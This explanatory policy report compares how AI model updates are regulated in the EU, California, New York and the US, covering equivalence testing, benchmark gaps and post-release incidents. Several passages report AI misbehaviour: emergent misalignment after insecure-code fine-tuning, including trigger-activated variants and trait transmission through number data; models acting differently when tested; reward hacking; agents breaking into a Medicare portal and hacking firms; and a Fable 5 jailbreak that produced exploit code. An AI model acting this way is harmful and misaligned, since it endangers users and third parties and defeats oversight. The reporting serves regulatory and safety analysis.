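The second example is a product trigger, and it covers most of the ways developers update a model. The measure lists further post-training, additional tools and more computation per answer. The other examples can require a new report on an unchanged model. For instance, if researchers invent a better way to draw out a model's abilities, the developer may have to reassess the model months after releasing it.

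A developer that deliberately makes a material change of this kind must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For the assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. When the grounds for an update arise in some other way, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish both the assessment and the report.

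Developers must also update the report for their most capable models every six months. They can skip this if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

Measure 7.6 depends heavily on what the developer notices. The code sets no numerical threshold for a "material" change, and a developer that has not measured a change may sincerely see no grounds for a new report. Signatories therefore commit to running lighter tests, which may be automated, at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of time or training, or when they give the model new tools. These tests make developers more likely to notice gradual changes, but do not help with a fault that no test covers.

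The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, does not approve updates in advance. It receives the updated report within five business days of the company signing it off. The company sometimes has up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In Canada, by contrast, nobody may sell food from a retransformed plant until Health Canada has confirmed its decision in writing.

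### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it determines "when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer therefore writes its own test, much as Canadian plant breeders judge for themselves whether a trait is novel. It must publish and follow that test, which gives outsiders a standard to check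 it against. Smaller developers must also report substantial modifications, but they do not have to publish a test for recognising them.

The report can be brief. Every covered developer lists basic facts about the model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that the model commits without real human supervision, or a model escaping control. An update that made a model flatter its users would not need an assessment under this definition. The state does not have to approve anything, and the developer can publish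 the report at the moment of release.

New York has largely copied these rules. Its RAISE Act originally did not require such a report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and applied only to models that had cost more than $100 million to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's wording for modified models and, like California, leaves the developer to decide what it means.

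New York could still develop a more precise test, because the amendment allows rulemaking and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to implement the act. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

Both laws leave out many companies that extend a model's abilities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a business that only builds applications on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. Such a business could connect the model to powerful new tools without having to publish anything. It is less certain whether the laws cover a company that fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model, because neither makes clear whether the original developer's computation counts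 towards that company's total.

### Federal rules and bills

The US federal government has no binding rule on which updates need review. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in Lawfare. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details. If the framework covered every named release, full 30-day reviews would overlap, since OpenAI released GPT‑6.1 Sol and GPT‑6.1 Terra 27 days apart.

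Three major bills were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so its effect on updates would depend on which ones counted as releases. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see updates still in development.

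### An update with little training and much new ability

Suppose a developer trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then adds a round of reinforcement learning that uses 2 × 10²⁴, or 1% as many. The developer also gives the model a tool for running code and ten times as long to reason. The model's success rate on a test of cyberattacks rises from 20% to 60%.

| Rule | What it depends on | Effect on this update |
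|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Training computation | None, because the law already covers the model |
| EU one-third threshold | Training by an outside company | None, because the original developer made the change |
| EU high-risk rules | Compliance or purpose of an assessed system | New assessment only if the model is part of a high-risk system and the change was unplanned and substantial |
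| Measure 7.6 | Material change in abilities, tendencies or tools | Full assessment before release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | "Substantially modified" | New transparency report if the developer's own test requires one |

Measure 7.6 handles this case best because it concerns the model's abilities and lists all three methods the developer used. But it works only if the developer runs the cyberattack test with the new tool and the longer thinking time. A developer that tested the model under its old settings might still find a success rate close to 20%.

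The rules based on computation do worse if the details change slightly. If an outside company had made the same update, the extra training would have reached only 3% of the EU's threshold for becoming a provider. If the original model had taken 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the updated one would have taken 9 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The developer would then not have to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designated the model. California's law would not cover the updated model, however capable it became.

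Computation thresholds are still useful for deciding which developers must test their models. A developer can estimate its computation before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The estimate also takes little work, and most small companies can see at once that the law does not apply to them. But computation is a poor guide to which updates developers should test, because the second and third changes in the example required no training.

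### The warning from crop law

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* uses the EU's crop law as a warning against technical triggers. The history supports this warning, since gene editing did not fit the 2001 directive, which led to a court case and then a new regulation. Rules based on training computation now have a similar problem, because developers can also make a model more capable by giving it longer to think.

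The comparison has limits. EU legislators took 25 years to give edited plants their own rules, but the AI Act lets the Commission adjust the thresholds and add indicators without a new law. The Commission can also use designation to cover models that fall below the threshold. Europe's old crop law had no comparable way to cover a hazardous plant produced by ordinary breeding.

The paper makes an exception for catastrophic risk. This is reasonable because testing a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money, whereas nobody can reverse the harm if regulators wait for a more precise definition and a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The exception justifies using a crude technical threshold to require tests, but not treating models below it as safe.

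### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the trigger should instead be a characteristic of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. A covered company's duties would extend to all its relevant work, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model had become a new one. The approach would also address dangers that arise before release, such as poorly secured models or a powerful model given too much freedom inside the company. Small firms would remain exempt.

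Current rules already do some of this. California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and, generally, to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Signatories of the EU's code commit to making a senior person responsible for monitoring systemic risk, who may not also run research or product development, and to a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about that risk. Duties like these address a weakness that no threshold can detect, which is that a developer can choose to launch despite a warning from its own testers, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

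The main weakness is that spending and revenue are poor measures of danger. A small group can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it for a harmful purpose at low cost, and a rule aimed at large companies would not cover that group. SB 53's revenue test leaves another gap because a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a very capable model and have to file only the basic report.

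A rule for companies also lets each company decide which updates to test, and officials learn of a bad decision only if they look. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with minor manufacturing changes, but they can inspect a company's records. An AI regulator would need similar access, and staff who could understand the records. Even a careful company can miss something it did not think to check for, as Recombinetics did with the bacterial DNA in its cattle.

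## Can an updated model be shown to be as safe as the one it replaces?

Food regulators assess a new crop by comparing it with a familiar one, and the EU lets AI developers do something similar. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a developer can skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a new version may qualify for one risk but not another. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

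### The reference model

The code calls the comparator a "safe reference model". An earlier model can serve as one if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the code in July 2025. Alternatively, its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
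- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risk unacceptable.

Some models qualify under the clause on earlier models even though they never went through the code's own assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models large enough to come under the systemic-risk rules. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, written when the code came out, gives o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. American medical device law similarly accepts devices that were on sale before 1976. Food law also relies on past use, but people had eaten potatoes for centuries, while some of these models had been available for only a few months.

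The clause matters less as time passes. A new model must generally score no higher than its reference on tests of dangerous skills, and models from early 2025 are weak by current standards. Those models can serve as references for small or specialised models, but the developer of a new flagship would need a recent reference that has been through the full assessment.

### The three conditions for a similar model

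The new model must also meet three conditions. First, after identifying the model's risks, the developer must foresee no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question. Second, the model's scores on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick standard tests, must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", though the developer may disregard a minor rise in ability that does not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it is.

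The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty, including measurement error. Each comparison covers only one version of each model, so if a company sells one version with a code-running tool and another without it, each needs its own comparison.

The condition on differences covers only known differences, and a developer cannot know of a change it has not measured, such as the sycophancy in GPT‑4o.

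The code does not explicitly state whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. It probably cannot, because it may not have undergone every part of the full assessment that a reference model needs. If it could, minor increases in risk would accumulate from version to version, as they can in the chains of comparison used for American hip implants.

### What the developer no longer has to do

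A model that qualifies is exempt from four duties:

- The developer does not have to find independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release.
- It does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards, which would otherwise include access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It does not have to update the Model Report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk that the developer has identified.
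- It does not have to publish a summary of the report, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also explains.

The developer still has to assess the risks, run its own tests and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. The exemption therefore mainly reduces outside scrutiny.

The public can't easily learn how developers use Appendix 2. Developers give their reasons in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, and they don't have to publish a summary if the model qualifies. A company could rely on the exemption for years without the public finding out, or learning how large a difference it had treated as negligible.

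A reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover a dangerous ability in it. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete the work it skipped. Other parts of the code may require faster action, since a developer is not allowed to keep selling a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. But a developer could release and withdraw a model in less than six months. OpenAI withdrew its GPT‑5.1 models from ChatGPT after about four months.

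### When two scores are close enough

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 500 questions about a dangerous skill. The old version answers 30% correctly and the new one 32%. The difference is not statistically significant, because two equally skilled models would differ by at least this much about half the time.

That result does not show that the skill has stayed the same. The standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is:

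2 + 1.645 × 2.9 ≈ 6.8 points

If the developer had agreed beforehand to accept a rise of up to 3 points, the new version would fail. The equivalence test used for crops has an upper and a lower limit, but the developer needs only the upper one, because a model doesn't become less safe by getting worse at something dangerous.

A larger test would give a clearer answer. If both versions truly score *p* and the largest acceptable rise is *L*, the number of questions needed for each version is about:

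*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *L*²

The value 1.645 gives a model whose true rise equals *L* at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.84 gives a model with no rise an 80% chance. If *p* is 30% and *L* is 3 points, *n* is about 2,900.

The developer can use fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones and comparing their answers to each. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Suppose only the new version solves 30 of the 500 questions, only the old one solves 20, and they agree on the other 450. The difference is still 2 points, but the upper bound falls to about 4.3. That is too high to pass, but the developer now needs a much smaller test to reach a conclusion, as the table shows.

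| Largest acceptable rise | Questions per version, if each gets different ones | Questions, if both get the same ones and disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,040 | 250 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 690 |
| 1 point | 26,000 | 6,200 |

The code lists sample size and statistical power among the signs of a sound test, but it does not define how small a difference must be to count as negligible. Developers need some margin, because a new model exactly as capable as the old one would still score higher on at least one of ten benchmarks about 999 times in 1,000. But if a developer uses the test's margin of error as the limit, a smaller test will allow a larger rise in capability. The code's preference for light-weight benchmarks adds to this problem, because a quick test may have too few questions to rule out a material rise.

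Benchmarks also contain mistakes that a larger sample does not remove. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. The official answers to 16 of them were wrong or made no physical sense. If a model can never score on 16% of the questions, a rise of 3 points on the rest will raise its overall score by only about 2.5 points.

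### What the questions cover

More questions help only if they test the relevant dangers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Leading developers cited five of these benchmarks in their public documents, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers used an AI model to sort the questions by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU code, after checking that its judgements agreed closely with those of human experts on 597 questions.

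On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. (A question could count towards more than one category.) Very few dealt with dangerous abilities:

| Ability | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Carrying out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
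| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Even by pooling all 31 questions on cyberattacks, a developer would learn little about an update. If the old and new versions each scored about 30%, and the developer did not compare their answers question by question, it could rule out only a rise of more than about 19 percentage points.

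Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four main risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to weapons, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control. The manipulation figure is generous because it includes every question on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

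These results do not show that developers ignore the other dangers, because the researchers left out coding benchmarks and confidential tests. They also excluded SecureBio, although they list it among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic report using. Under Appendix 2, benchmarks should be relevant to the particular risk, so a good score on general knowledge would not be enough. To follow the code, a developer has to build or commission more specialised tests instead of relying only on the best-known public ones, but outsiders may be unable to examine them.

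### Average scores and consistency

Two models with similar average scores may differ in how consistently they perform. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved each original, and at least one AI model had failed each task while the researchers were building the test.

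The researchers gave each model 16 attempts at each family of four tasks, four attempts per task. A model's ceiling is the share of families in which it got at least one answer right, and its floor is the share in which it got all 16 right. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and had a ceiling of 100%, but their floors averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

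Two versions of an OpenAI model show why this matters for updates. GPT‑6 Astra scored 96.8% on single attempts and the later GPT‑6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. But their floors were 83.4% and 92.4%, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. A developer that looked only at single attempts might have concluded that nothing had changed.

Reasoning effort also affected the floor more than the ceiling. When Kelly and colleagues raised it from low to high for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's floor rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its ceiling stayed near 100%. More reasoning helped much less with images, and misread images accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. A test without images would have made most of the models look considerably more reliable.

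The tasks were harmless, and because the researchers chose ones that models had failed, the results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. But the same distinction applies to dangerous skills and to safeguards. A criminal who can recognise a working answer may need only one success in many attempts, so testers should measure a model's best result across repeated attempts at a dangerous task. A safeguard has to hold every time, so they should measure its worst result. If an update reduces the share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks from 99.9% to 99.8%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts gets through rises from 63% to 86%.

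### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers test the skill that an update is meant to change, but training on one skill can alter behaviour elsewhere. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, which the researchers first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT‑4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for programming help and the reply contained code with a security flaw, without any warning.

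The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another AI model to grade the answers. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, recommended illegal acts or said that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. With the newer GPT‑4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

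Betley and colleagues also trained models on three other datasets to find out what had caused the change. One contained secure code, and another contained replies that complied with harmful requests. The third contained the same insecure code, but users had asked for it, for example for teaching. None of these models changed in a similar way. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the insecure code matters more than the code itself.

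Many comparisons between the old and new models would have missed the problem. The fine-tuned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals might have shown no change. In one variation, the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Asking for replies as Python code, which resembled the training examples, also made harmful answers more common and revealed them in some models that had seemed unaffected.

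The difficulty was choosing suitable questions, not collecting enough answers. If 20% of a model's answers to such questions are harmful, a sample of 50 will almost certainly reveal the problem. Some existing benchmarks did detect the change. The fine-tuned models differed markedly from the comparison models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on Machiavelli, which measures unethical choices in social situations. These results are a good argument for running a broad set of tests after any further training, including tests unrelated to the training's purpose.

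Later studies have found the effect with other kinds of training data. Models trained on examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time. Training that rewarded models for exploiting loopholes in their tasks had a similar effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage was broad but varied from question to question. Measurements of a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. Such predictions might eventually help testers choose questions, but they do not yet replace testing the finished model.

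Inspecting the training data may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences, then removed any that contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A developer could read such data, see nothing wrong, and honestly report that it knew of no relevant difference between its old and new models.

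Ordinary updates may not carry the same danger. These researchers used deliberately bad data, and one of the later studies found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it. Betley and colleagues also warn that answers to their questions may not predict real harm. But ordinary training can also spread unwanted behaviour, as it did with ChatGPT's goblins.

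### What developers can do that plant breeders cannot

Some models also act differently when they recognise a test, which crops cannot do. In most other respects, models are much easier to compare than plants. A developer can keep an exact copy of the old model and give both versions identical inputs as often as it can afford. Two plots of maize never have quite the same soil and weather, and each trial takes a season. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers for their main comparison alone. If a computer can mark the answers, running 2,900 questions is cheap, and a large developer has little excuse for a test too small to detect a material rise.

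Copying also helps engineers find the cause of a change, because they can remove parts of an update one at a time, as Anthropic did with the instructions for Claude Code. If someone later invents a better test, engineers can run it on both the old and new models, which keeps the comparison fair. Investigators of the LibertyLink rice could not go back and test the early seed because nobody had kept it.

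A developer can search for differences it did not think to test for by giving both versions a large sample of ordinary requests and studying the replies that differ. Like the molecular profiling of crops, this would turn up far too many differences, because an update meant to improve a model changes many replies.

Writing good test questions is harder than running them. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 complete families of tasks and kept 136. They discarded 64 because too few people could solve the original task, and 115 because an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers. Those tasks were simple puzzles, whereas testing whether a model helps a novice make a weapon may require volunteers, and a developer cannot test the old and updated models with identical people. In long tasks, the two models receive identical inputs only at the start, because each model's actions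 affect what it sees next.

Repeated testing can therefore show quite convincingly that an update has not raised a measured skill by more than a chosen amount, but it provides much weaker evidence that nothing else has become more dangerous. Such testing may be enough for a smaller, less capable version of a fully assessed model if the developer has added no new tools and kept the same safeguards. It is not enough after substantial new training, and the exemption from outside evaluation is then hard to justify. Outsiders are more likely to ask questions that the developer overlooked, as happened with the hornless cattle. The Commission could keep the lighter reporting duties for similar models but require outside tests after substantial new training. It could also require developers to state the largest acceptable rise in the measured skill and the number of test questions before they see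 the results.

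## What can be done when a model's ability is found only after release?

Some abilities and faults appear only once people are using a model. Someone then has to notice the problem, report it, decide whether to withdraw the model, and repair it. AI regulators have better tools than crop regulators for some of these steps and worse ones for others.

### Noticing

Most leading models are hosted on computers the developer controls, so the developer can record every request, search for patterns of misuse and read reasoning that the model does not show to users. The European Commission's Code of Practice lists such methods for monitoring a model after release, along with user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. Developers can also search old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI searched billions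 of past test and training runs for incidents it had missed.

Outside researchers see much less, because they can question a model and study its answers but cannot read other people's conversations. Under the code, some independent evaluators can also read a model's reasoning, unless the model falls under the exemption for similarly safe models. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure rules, and those rules cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections matter because outsiders discovered most of the crop problems that companies had missed.

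An AI regulator starts with an advantage over a biotechnology regulator, because an AI developer has records of how its model is used, while no seed company has a record of what happened in every field. But those records belong to the developer, and the developer has none for copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

### Reporting

Under the Code of Practice, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident. The time depends on what the model directly or indirectly led to:

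| Deadline | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's parameters |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights |

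A developer must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was the cause. The first report covers the harm, the events that led to it and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. A final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days after the incident has been dealt with.

An incident in Australia shows how much such deadlines could help. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.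 The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

The EU's code does not require reports to Australia. If Australia had had a five-day rule, and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, because the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the breach. The government would also have needed someone ready to read the report.

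A larger gap is that the deadlines apply only after a serious incident has occurred. If researchers discover that a released model can do something dangerous before anyone has used it to do harm, the developer has no fixed deadline for reassessing the model. Near misses have no deadline of their own, although a report on a serious incident must include any that seem connected to it. Canadian crop developers, by contrast, must report new information about a plant's risks immediately, even if the plant has caused no harm.

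### Deciding

The developer makes the first decision. If a company that has signed the Code of Practice judges a model's systemic risks unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary until it has reduced them.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes restriction and recall as powers for serious cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web. The Commission says it will usually try discussions with the developer first.

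The power to evaluate models gives the Commission a considerable advantage over crop regulators, who rely mainly on the applicant's own trials. The Commission can test the same model that customers use and have results within days, but it needs enough experts to do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

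The Commission may soon test these powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was studying the two companies' answers about AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Formal investigations could begin that month. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such cases. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers agents that a company was only testing.

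The United States has no comparable law. When its government wanted to stop a released model in June 2026, it turned to export controls.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend software. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone that evening.

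According to Reuters reporter Freifeld, the letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both were new uses of the law. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using software remotely was not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible on its face.

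The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

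Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models and tasks, which others can check more easily than Sacks's general description. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. If the comparison is right, foreign spies could have got whatever the jailbreak gave them from Kimi, a Chinese company's model. The government would then have needed a different reason for its directive, such as the danger that someone would find a broader jailbreak. Nobody had found one for Fable 5, but the danger was real, since Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it expects people to find broad jailbreaks eventually.

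The way the government reached its decision made the dispute hard to settle. Commerce did not publish the letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says this left the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

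The withdrawal affected people who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, and that the ban covered people defending computer networks in partner countries.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued the US government over losing Fable 5 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This is a litigant's claim about a model that had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models remained available. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year could do much more damage. A technology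 industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to become more reluctant to buy American AI.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

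Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, quick warning of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much of this the government demanded. Anthropic described the promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and the Commerce Secretary attributed the decision to a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach foreign military users, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

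No crop regulator could stop a product worldwide in one evening. But a regulator that can act this quickly can also do a lot of harm by mistake, so it needs a published standard for when to act, which the Commerce Department did not have. The EU's powers are better suited to the task because legislators wrote them for AI models.

### Repairing a model, and what withdrawal cannot undo

Repairing a hosted model is quick because the developer controls every copy. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT‑4o in about a day, whereas handlers of American maize kept testing for StarLink for years. Anthropic took less than three weeks to build a safeguard against the Amazon technique and bring Fable 5 back.

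That repair made the ability harder to reach but did not remove it from the model, so a different jailbreak might still succeed. Anthropic and several other companies are therefore drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The current proposal would score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. This scale could supply part of the standard that was missing in June, but a regulator would still have to choose the score that justifies a withdrawal, because the companies have a commercial interest in setting it high.

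Open-weight models are much harder to deal with because, as Tech Policy Press points out, nobody can practically contain a model's distribution once its developer has published the weights. The developer can stop offering the download, but it cannot delete existing copies or force their owners to install a new classifier. A recall order from the Commission would have the same limit. Crop regulators could at least find StarLink by testing grain as it moved through mills and ports, but a private copy of a model may never pass through any place where an official could look for it.

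Withdrawing a model also doesn't erase what people have learned from it. Someone who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. The remedy is to repair the software, but a sudden withdrawal may take away the tool the bank's engineers were using to do so.

Developers who withdraw a model version can reduce the disruption to businesses that depend on it by keeping an older model available. Anthropic now passes requests to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's classifiers block them. A fallback like this works only if the older model lacks the fault and can do the job.

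### Staged access

Because some releases are hard to reverse, a developer may give a model to a few users before everyone else. The Code of Practice suggests starting with vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and holding back the parameters at first. Staged access resembles the confined release of a new crop, but Canada's limits on field trials are legally binding, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own stages.

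Even a small first release can reveal a rare fault. Testers would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but it would appear about 50 times if 1% of 500 million users held one conversation each. That may be enough for the developer to notice it, provided somebody recognises it as a fault.

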